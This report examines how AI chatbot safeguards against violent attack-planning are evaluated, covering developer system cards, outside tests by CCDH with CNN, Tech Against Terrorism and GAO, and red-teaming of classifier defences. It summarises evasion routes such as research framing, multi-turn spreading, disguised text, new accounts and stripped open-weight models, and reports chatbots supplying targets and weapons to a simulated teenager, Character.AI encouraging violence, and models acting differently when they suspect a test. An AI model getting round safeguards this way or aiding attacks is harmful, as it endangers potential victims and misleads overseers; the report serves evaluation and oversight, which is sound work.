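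In the conversation tests on the API, the model behind Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on violent extremism, biological weapons, and tracking and surveillance. Anthropic's reviewers found it slightly more willing to speak as an extremist character when the simulated user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise. They also saw it help before establishing what the user wanted, or relax a limit it had set earlier. In several areas, it still refused to provide the most dangerous operational steps. The claude.ai instructions reduced the problems.

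Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described results broadly comparable to Opus 5's. The harmless response rate for single messages was slightly lower, again mainly because of illegal drugs. In conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. The decline on tracking and surveillance could matter for violence, since someone planning to attack a particular person may first want help finding them.

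The card for Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed some decline in the model's harmlessness results but was not worried, because most of the rates were still very high. Mowshowitz suspected that in many of the apparent failures the rubric was wrong and the model had responded correctly. This is plausible because researchers have found many labelling errors in public test sets, but outsiders would need to see the model's replies to check.

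OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety category. One test, unusually relevant to attack planning, uses conversations about self-harm and violent activities in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation may. OpenAI also ran these prompts with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and Astra improved on every set. This is one of the few published tests on violence to include a safeguard outside the model, and it addresses users who spread worrying questions over several days.

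OpenAI also tests what the model does when it can take actions as well as write replies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists requests for help planning a violent attack as an example of what Astra now handles more safely in that setting. A separate set of jailbreak prompts covers violence, biology and cybersecurity. The 91.5% figure OpenAI gives elsewhere for Astra's refusals under attack comes from cybersecurity tests, so it does not measure how often Astra refuses requests for violence.

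### Why scores near 100% carry little information

Developers' tests often become too easy for the models, a problem known as saturation. In Anthropic's testing in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly 99.78% of the time. A test with scores this high can still show that a model has become much worse, but it can hardly distinguish one good model from another. The few remaining failures may be ambiguous prompts or grading mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests for this reason. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks because models had come close to the maximum score on its older "Standard" evaluations.

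Anthropic updates its tests between system cards, and older models score differently when it retests them. Only scores within one table are comparable, and sometimes only roughly, so the drop from 99.78% for Opus 4.5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1 does not show that safety collapsed.

A direct request for help with a murder is also easy for a model to recognise. Developers train their models on such requests, and the guard-model results showed how much plain wording and familiar prompts can raise a score. A high harmless response rate on these prompts is good evidence that the model refuses blunt requests, but much weaker evidence that it responds safely when a user asks a series of ordinary-sounding questions.

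Anthropic's results for suicide and self-harm show how much scores can differ between single messages and conversations. On the API, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 99.30% for single messages but an appropriate response rate of only 60% for conversations, give or take 14 points. With the claude.ai instructions, the two figures were 100% and 94%. The conversation tests use a stricter measure, and the gap for violence may be larger or smaller. Even so, a score for single messages can't be assumed to carry over to a long exchange.

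OpenAI's harder tests have the opposite problem, because it built them around cases that its existing models were not handling well. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a low score doesn't mean that ChatGPT usually fails. Choosing prompts this way can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose that an old model and a new one each give a bad reply to 1% of 10,000 prompts, and that their failures are unrelated. On a test built from the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 99%, although the two are equally safe. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect will be smaller, and Astra's gains may well be mostly genuine. OpenAI acknowledges the effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected older models to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

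Averages can hide a weak category. If Anthropic's 16 policy areas had equal numbers of prompts and all of Fable 5.1's failures on claude.ai fell in one area, the model would fail on about 7.5% of the prompts there while still scoring 99.53% overall. The actual failures are more spread out, but a lawyer or expert who needs a figure for violent extremism should still take it from the card's results for that area and check whether it covers single messages or conversations.

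The number of test cases also matters. Anthropic's new conversation test for influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a violence test of that size produced no failures, the true failure rate on similar conversations could still be nearly 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. It could be higher if conversations from the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The margins of error in a system card reflect this chance variation but not differences between the test prompts and what real users write.

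### Recall and false alarms for deployed classifiers

The classifier figures in the Claude cards and announcements mostly concern cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards in those two fields. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

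For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports recall, and Fable 5.1's classifiers achieved the maximum score on its test. For biology, the published numbers concern false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mainly to stop the system from interrupting ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results.

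Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from early testing, in which Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms, more misses or both, so the counts alone can't establish Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before.

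Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding from real use that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This shows how rarely the filters interrupted people, but it isn't a miss rate, because nobody has counted the harmful requests among the sessions that passed.

None of these numbers measures how well a classifier detects threats, plans for a shooting or questions about homemade explosives. Models have extra safeguards against biological weapons because of the number of people these weapons could kill. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons, and gives it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable. An expert who cited the strength of those safeguards in a case about a knife attack would be describing a different system from the one relevant to the case.

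### The cost of refusing legitimate users

A chatbot that refused every message would score 100% for harmless responses, so Anthropic and OpenAI also measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. OpenAI says Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgemental caveats. The harmless prompts that Opus 4.5 refused in Anthropic's tests were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, subjects that students, journalists and people who work in prevention have good reasons to ask about.

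In the table of Anthropic's results, adding the claude.ai instructions to Fable 5.1 reduced failures on harmful prompts by almost five percentage points and increased over-refusals by about a third of a point. Because legitimate questions are much more common than harmful ones, the added over-refusals could still outnumber the harmful replies prevented. If there were 100 legitimate questions on sensitive subjects for every harmful request, the instructions would cause 34 wrongful refusals for every five harmful replies they prevented. Many providers would still accept that, since a refused novelist loses little and a harmful reply could contribute to a death. At some point, though, stricter refusals make the product useless for history, fiction and news.

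The same concern applies to classifier thresholds. For cybersecurity, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5, accepting more false alarms while it works to reduce them. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* explains that business customers can set their own blocking thresholds for categories such as dangerous content. Two products built on the same Gemini model can therefore block different requests, and readers can't tell from Google's own test results which threshold a particular customer chose.

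### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't rerun these evaluations because the developers keep most of the prompts private. They have good reason to, since OpenAI's test conversations draw on real use, and any published prompt can end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test. But readers then can't judge whether a prompt labelled "violent extremism" resembles what an attacker would ask, or whether the grader passed replies that a police officer would find alarming. Differences in prompts and grading may partly explain the gap between developers' scores and the results of the test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN.

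The disclosures also vary between companies. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for GPT 5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's in *GPT 5.5: The System Card*. In 2025 the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked key safety results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers. Even full disclosure wouldn't make a safe completion rate from OpenAI comparable with a harmless response rate from Anthropic, because each company uses its own prompts, policies and metrics.

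Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The effect on how they handle violent requests is unknown, but a model that recognises a test could be more careful than it would be with a real user.

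The largest gap in the public record is how well safeguards handle requests for violence in live use. Developers do have relevant data. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring its safety categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards in response. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published block rates on samples of real traffic, which a language model graded in a way that protects users' privacy. One set of samples came from traffic flagged by its monitoring probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. That set can show how the safeguards treat flagged requests, but it excludes any requests the probes missed.

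## Outside tests of chatbots on attack-planning requests

Outsiders can't see the developers' prompts or live traffic, but anyone can open an account, ask a chatbot for help with an attack and publish how often it gave any. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, a counter-terrorism nonprofit, the audit office of the US Congress, and a campaign group working with CNN all did this. Each found that chatbots helped more readily than one would expect from the developers' own scores. The three tests put different requests to different models and counted the answers differently, so their percentages can't be ranked or averaged.

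### Ten chatbots and two invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, ran its test with CNN in November and December 2025 and published it in March 2026. Researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, on ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. They wrote 18 scenarios, nine for each country. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* lists school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings with political or religious motives among the attacks.

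In each scenario the boy asked four questions in a fixed order, according to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian version of CNN's article. The first suggested a troubled state of mind, the second was about past attacks, and the last two were about a target and a weapon. CCDH scored only the answers to the last two. According to Gizmodo, the researchers ran each combination twice, so 18 scenarios with two scored questions each produced 72 scored replies per chatbot and 720 in all.

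The order matters because many of the scored questions would be unremarkable alone, but the boy asked them after sending two messages that the chatbot should have treated as warning signs. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the researchers also planted clues such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas. The test therefore mainly measures whether a chatbot uses what a user said earlier in the same conversation.

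CCDH counted a reply as assistance if it gave the boy information he could act on. Examples in its slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), include where to buy weapons near a particular place, which weapons do the most harm, and maps of schools and political offices. Much of that is public, so a reply could count as assistance without revealing anything secret or hard to find. CCDH also recorded whether the chatbot refused and whether it tried to talk the user out of violence.

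### Results, and how precise they are

Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their scored replies. Perplexity did so in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while My AI and Claude refused more than half the time. Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* reports that ChatGPT assisted in 61%. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, across all ten, about 75% of replies gave assistance and 12% discouraged the user.

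Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies, or about 55 of 72. If 12% of all 720 replies were discouraging, or about 86, Claude wrote nearly two thirds of them. The other nine chatbots discouraged the user only about 5% of the time. Character.AI, which lets people talk to role-playing characters, actively encouraged violence seven times, and in six of those cases it also helped with the planning.

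These results are easy to misquote. "Eight in ten" is the share of chatbots that assisted more than half the time, while about three quarters of all replies gave assistance. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, gives nine chatbots and nine scenarios. The Indian Express reports that Meta AI assisted in all 18 scenarios, which is consistent with the 97% figure because the two of its 72 replies that gave no help came in scenarios where other replies did. CCDH's report is the safer source for the numbers.

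With 72 replies per chatbot, chance alone could move a result by several points. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error, where *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of replies, is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For ChatGPT, with *p* = 0.61 and *n* = 72, the margin is 11 points, giving a range of about 50% to 72%. This assumes that the 72 replies were independent, which they weren't, because the researchers asked each question twice and a chatbot that gives the map in one run will probably give it in the other. If the two runs always agreed, there would effectively be only 36 observations, and the margin would be 16 points. If all four replies in each scenario always agreed, there would be 18, and the margin would be 23 points.

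So the test can't establish that ChatGPT helps "more than half the time" in conversations like these. It can distinguish ChatGPT from Perplexity, because even the widest of those ranges stops at 84%. The margin also doesn't account for the choice of scenarios, which CCDH picked to represent plausible attacks rather than drawing them at random.

### Two very different scores for ChatGPT

ChatGPT assisted in 61% of the scored replies, so it withheld help in about 39%. CNN compared that result with OpenAI's own evaluation, where the score was near perfect, but both results can be accurate.

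Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Developers' standard tests consist largely of blunt requests, while CCDH's scored questions sounded ordinary and followed earlier messages that contained the warning signs. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99% of blunt requests and 39% of questions like CCDH's. It would score 96% on a test with 95% blunt requests and 5% questions like CCDH's, but 39% on CCDH's test. The 95% is invented, but the example shows that the mix of prompts alone can produce both scores.

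The graders also applied different rules. In one of CCDH's scenarios, ChatGPT showed a map of a high school campus to a boy who had expressed interest in school violence. CCDH treats that as help with an attack. A grader using a developer's policy might pass the response because a campus map contains no instructions for violence, or might fail it because of the boy's earlier messages. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* quotes OpenAI's rule that the assistant should refuse if a user asks it to "facilitate illicit behaviour", which doesn't specify how strong the hints must be before providing a map counts as facilitation.

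Claude shows a similar gap, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to OpenAI. In Anthropic's tests from the same period, Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to perfect on single harmful messages. CCDH found Claude the safest of the ten chatbots, but it did not refuse every time. CCDH may have tested a different Claude model, and the two measures aren't the same, but one would expect a drop like this when the danger is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. Anthropic's later self-harm tests fit this explanation, since scores were much lower for whole conversations.

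Which figure better estimates how often ChatGPT refuses depends on the conversation. OpenAI's evaluation is closer to the case of someone who openly asks for instructions, and CCDH's is closer to that of someone who spends a while talking about grievances and past attacks before turning to practical matters.

### What the companies said

OpenAI called the study flawed, and Gizmodo questioned its statistical rigour. Some criticism is fair, because the grading rule treats giving out a public address much like giving advice on weapons, and the headline about each company rests on only a few dozen related replies. But these problems affect the exact percentages more than the main finding. A somewhat too strict scoring rule wouldn't explain why two chatbots assisted almost every time while Claude mostly recognised the risk.

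OpenAI and Google both said that newer models were already in place. A Google spokesperson, quoted in Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), added that an internal review found its current model responding appropriately to "the vast majority" of the prompts and giving nothing "actionable" beyond what a library or the open web would provide. Google may be right about how little the information added. Specialists disagree about whether public availability makes such help harmless, and that dispute doesn't settle whether the chatbot should have noticed what the boy was planning. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, Microsoft also reported fixes, and Character.AI pointed to its product's disclaimers.

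CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, argued that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal" and that the risk is entirely preventable. He cited Claude as proof that the technology exists. One of Claude's refusals, reprinted by Gizmodo, included a list of the boy's earlier questions, a statement of concern about the pattern and contacts for help. This is good evidence that a commercial chatbot can connect the messages in a conversation. But Claude also sometimes failed to refuse, so calling the risk entirely preventable goes too far.

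The test also doesn't measure how refusing every question would affect users with harmless reasons for asking, because all 720 scored replies were to a boy planning an attack. Testers could ask the same final questions after a harmless opening, such as a conversation about a school open day or a camping trip, and count those refusals too. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether a chatbot with few failures responded to the context or just tends to refuse questions about certain subjects.

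### Twenty-seven models and a third of replies

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. Each test sends a model one question and grades its answer. The testers used no jailbreaks or follow-up questions, and they didn't try again after a refusal.

Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models produced almost 2,500 graded replies. Divided evenly, that is about 92 per model, only slightly more than CCDH collected per chatbot. The organisation's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), instead says the models were tested "against almost 2,500 single-shot prompts", but sending 2,500 prompts to every model would have produced 67,500 replies.

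The organisation sorted replies by how far they complied and also judged their uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could readily get from public sources. It had software run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person would find in a comparable time and graded the difference between that and the replies. About a third of replies gave usable uplift. The comparison answers part of Google's objection to the CCDH test, because material that a search finds just as easily shouldn't count. However, a weak comparison search would make every model look more dangerous.

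Models refused fully in 57% of replies and complied with hedging in another 15%. Grading only the opening sentence of each reply would have counted both groups as refusals, for a rate of 72%. The remaining 28% fell into other categories, so the compliance rate is not the 43% of replies that weren't full refusals.

Refusals varied sharply by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests on avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. This fits tests of guard models, which do best on blunt and familiar requests. Many people can also lawfully buy a gun or a knife, so there is more reason for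 a model to answer when the request doesn't state a harmful purpose.

The figures for individual subjects are rough. The pilot covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, so if the replies were evenly spread, each model answered three or four prompts on each kind, barely enough to try one request in each of the testers' three wordings. The refusal rate of "about a third" for edged weapons may therefore be based on a handful of distinct requests put to many models, and different requests could give a noticeably different rate.

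### The same request with a different stated purpose

Each request came in three versions with the same technical content. One stated a harmful aim, one gave no aim, and one presented the user as a researcher. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim and 42% of those that presented the user as a researcher.

This is the pilot's most useful result for understanding evasion because it isolates the effect of reframing. The same models answered the same underlying requests, so differences in models or subjects can't explain the 25-point rise. A user who is refused can try another explanation in seconds. The models had no way to check the claim, so their answers depended on what the user chose to say.

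Some of the difference is deliberate policy. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, OpenAI told US auditors that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. Under that rule, compliance should be higher for the researcher. This is reasonable for questions about the history of an extremist movement, but it makes little sense for instructions that would be equally dangerous in anyone's hands. The headline figure of 42% isn't broken down by the severity of what the model supplied, so readers can't use it to separate acceptable answers from dangerous ones.

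The result is an average over the sample, so it doesn't show how a particular chatbot behaves. The stated purpose may have no effect on one model's answers but change another's every time.

### Which models are in the average

Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter them. The other four were closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's own service. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the closed models supplied about 15% of the replies. Most of the consumer chatbots named in court cases run on closed models, so the headline percentages mainly describe a different kind of model.

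Two of the 23 were builds from which third parties had removed the safety training, a process called abliteration. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Tech Against Terrorism included them deliberately, as a worst case, but they pull the averages towards failure. Assuming equal shares of the replies:

| | All 27 models | Without the two stripped builds |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% | about 61% |
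| Compliance, harmful purpose stated | 17% | about 11% |
| Compliance, research purpose stated | 42% | about 38% |
| Replies with usable uplift | about 33% | 28% or more |

The second column is an estimate that assumes the stripped builds complied at the same rate whatever purpose the user gave. The last row also assumes the extreme case, in which all their replies gave uplift. Without these builds, the models look safer overall, but reframing has a larger effect. Giving a research purpose then multiplies compliance by about 3.5, compared with 2.5 in the full sample.

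By the same arithmetic, the 57% average is consistent with very different refusal rates for the four closed models. If all four had refused every request, the 21 open-weight models with their safeguards intact would have refused 54% on average. If the four had refused nothing, those 21 would have averaged 73%. The published ranking rules out the second extreme, since Claude came out among the safest, but no one can derive ChatGPT's refusal rate from the average.

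The ranking also did not split neatly between open and closed models. Claude tied for first with Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and China's MiniMax was close behind. The two stripped builds and two models from the French company Mistral came last. A weak model may rank well simply because its poor answers give little uplift.

Models with their safeguards removed are a real danger, but they raise a different question from most cases involving commercial chatbots, because users don't have to get around refusals and no provider sees the conversation. The House Homeland Security Committee describes an April 2026 demonstration in which researchers showed members of Congress how models with and without safeguards respond to attack-planning requests. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the models without safeguards had answered everything. The demonstration didn't measure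 response rates, but his account is consistent with the 89% and 100% figures.

### One plan from each of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. Unlike the other testers, they kept going when a chatbot refused, and used common techniques to get past its safeguards. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't say which chatbot produced which plan.

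GAO checked the material with research, site visits and experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that they also contained errors, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date when the supposed event wasn't taking place. GAO assessed whether the information could help with planning and did not claim that an attack would have worked.

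Testing four chatbots once each can't produce a failure rate. GAO accepted this when Anthropic raised it, and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO also agreed the results captured one point in time and didn't support comparisons between platforms. Anthropic also objected that GAO had set no baseline for what its investigators could have done without a chatbot. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. This concern seems reasonable, since the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The test does show that persistent users with some skill could get attack-planning material from all four products that spring.

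GAO's test also shows the gap between companies' figures and outsiders'. One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told the agency that a third had drawn harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something safer. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators still got what they wanted. OpenAI reviewed 325 replies and identified three that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, its failure rate was just under 1%, yet GAO counted the test as a success for the attacker.

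Both counts can be right because one is per reply and the other is per attempt. If a chatbot fails on 1% of replies, independently each time, a user who sends 300 prompts has a 95% chance of at least one failure. Real failures cluster, and one bad reply may not be enough to plan an attack. Even so, a low failure rate per reply protects much less against a persistent user than against someone who asks once.

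### Real users, suspended accounts and newer models

Real users don't follow CCDH's script. Some would give up after a refusal, others would rephrase or move to another chatbot, and many people who ask about past attacks have no plan at all. None of these tests samples real users, so the results don't show how many people seek such help or how often they get it. Asking several questions also raises the chance of getting some help. At ChatGPT's 61% assistance rate, a user who asked four such questions would get help with at least one about 98% of the time if the replies were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because a chatbot that starts refusing a user tends to keep refusing.

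The tests also assess what the chatbot writes and mostly don't cover any review, ban or police report that follows. In GAO's tests, however, one company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't confidently attribute the removals to safety measures. An actual attacker would already have had the information by then, but a suspension may still lead to human review.

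Results may depend on the type of account used. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it moderates according to risk and that the paid American accounts in the test ranked as lower risk than free or foreign ones. Findings from those accounts may not apply to anonymous free users. Tests using a 13-year-old's account may likewise not show how a chatbot responds to adults.

How often a chatbot fails can depend more on the model than on the company that made it. NBC News tried a jailbreak on several OpenAI models in October 2025, according to Mediafax's *NBC News*. Two smaller models available in ChatGPT failed in nearly half of the tests, and two open-weight models failed in 97%. GPT-5, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, failed in none of 20 tests. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 17%, but the difference between GPT-5 and the other models is far too large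 to be chance. An expert therefore needs to know which model handled a conversation and when.

All of these results predate the models on sale in December 2026. GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash in spring 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. CCDH said in a May 2026 talk, recorded by Better Internet for Kids (2026), that it would also test "ChatGPT 6", but no results appear to be public yet. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against online extremism, is developing a benchmark of conversations about radicalisation with Digital Public Square, the nonprofit behind *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*. The benchmark could eventually cover exchanges that build up slowly, which single-question tests miss.

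OpenAI itself ran the closest thing to a retest, sending the requests behind the 325 replies to GPT-6 Astra. The newer model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the prompts behind all three earlier failures. This is encouraging, but the test was weaker than the original. GAO's investigators had chosen each prompt in response to what the older model had just written, and they could not adapt to the new model's replies when the same prompts were reused.

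## Adversarial testing and the effort evasion takes

In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, testers can change their approach after each refusal, as GAO's investigators could. A fixed list of prompts doesn't allow this. Testers record whether anyone got past the safeguards, how many attempts or hours it took, and whether the same method worked on other requests.

Adversarial testing can give a very different result from an average refusal rate. SC Media reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, blocked 100% of offensive cybersecurity tasks when nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic then ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4% of its attacks, compared with 56.6% against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic said it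 had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

### What counts as getting through

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a subject and produces detailed, specific harmful information. The researchers have in mind someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person needs help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is correct, so getting a single answer past the safeguards is of little use.

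This reasoning is much weaker for a shooting or a stabbing, because the attacker may want only one or two things from the chatbot, such as the hours when a building is busiest. A system could supply those and still count as secure against universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two lesser kinds of jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a minor one only gets answers to requests that the company blocks as a precaution. Anthropic and several other companies are also drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic scores a jailbreak zero overall if it adds nothing to what existing tools can do. A similar scale for violence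 would probably put most help with a knife attack at or near zero, even though the police might want to know that someone had asked for it.

### Routes past the safeguards

Users evade moderation in five broad ways. Reframing a request mainly defeats trained refusal, because the chatbot can't check the purpose a user gives. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, compliance was 17% when the stated aim was harmful and 42% when it was research. Spreading a request over a conversation defeats classifiers that check one message at a time, and sometimes trained refusal. Disguising the text defeats classifiers that don't recognise its meaning, especially those that process only the prompt or only the reply. Returning under a new account defeats bans and account monitoring, as the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case did for a time. Using an altered open-weight model avoids all of the provider's moderation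 layers.

The last route is the hardest to close because a developer can't patch a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and that users can disable any classifiers that come with it.

A user who gets past one safeguard on a hosted chatbot may still run into another. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy of layering safeguards "defence-in-depth".

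Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, and 49% and 32.3% under the two attacks. The researchers found this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. Lower accuracy would also matter less to someone asking a simple question about a weapon or a place than to someone trying to follow a long laboratory procedure.

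### Thousands of hours, or 27

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have the fullest public record of this kind of testing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first trial, in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but some extracted harmful information, and the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

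In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get its model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 and estimated that participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total.

These totals add up every tester's hours, including those of testers who failed, so they don't measure how long it takes to break the system. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of the same general design, testers found four universal jailbreaks, and the successful testers reported needing 27 hours on average. Similar safeguards could therefore be described either as having undergone thousands of hours of testing or as taking about a day to break.

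The newer system checks each reply together with the prompt that produced it, which makes disguises easier to spot. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

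| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

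The final version has the lowest jailbreak rate, but testers found only one jailbreak in it. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final version is probably harder to break, but these counts don't firmly establish that, and the test questions and reward scheme also changed between versions.

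Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. If such discoveries came at a steady rate, that result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours or so. A hundred testers would work that many hours in less than a day. The two-stage version gives a more direct reason for caution, because testers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak in it either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it said that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

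### The price in refusals and computing

The first practical version of Constitutional Classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic says the latest version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of queries. The company calls this an 87% drop in refusals from the original, but the drop is just under a third when compared with the older design in the table, which had been tuned differently.

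Those modest drawbacks apply to classifiers with a narrow target. Anthropic was far more cautious with Fable 5. It says it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and it eased that policy with the August update.

Blocking a specific evasion method can also increase false alarms. Soon after Fable 5 came out, Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1 because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. Meanwhile, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed little because weaker models could find the same software flaws. A provider can evidently block an evasion method within weeks, but only after someone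 reports it.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

Evasion has become much harder on some systems since the start of 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared two models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

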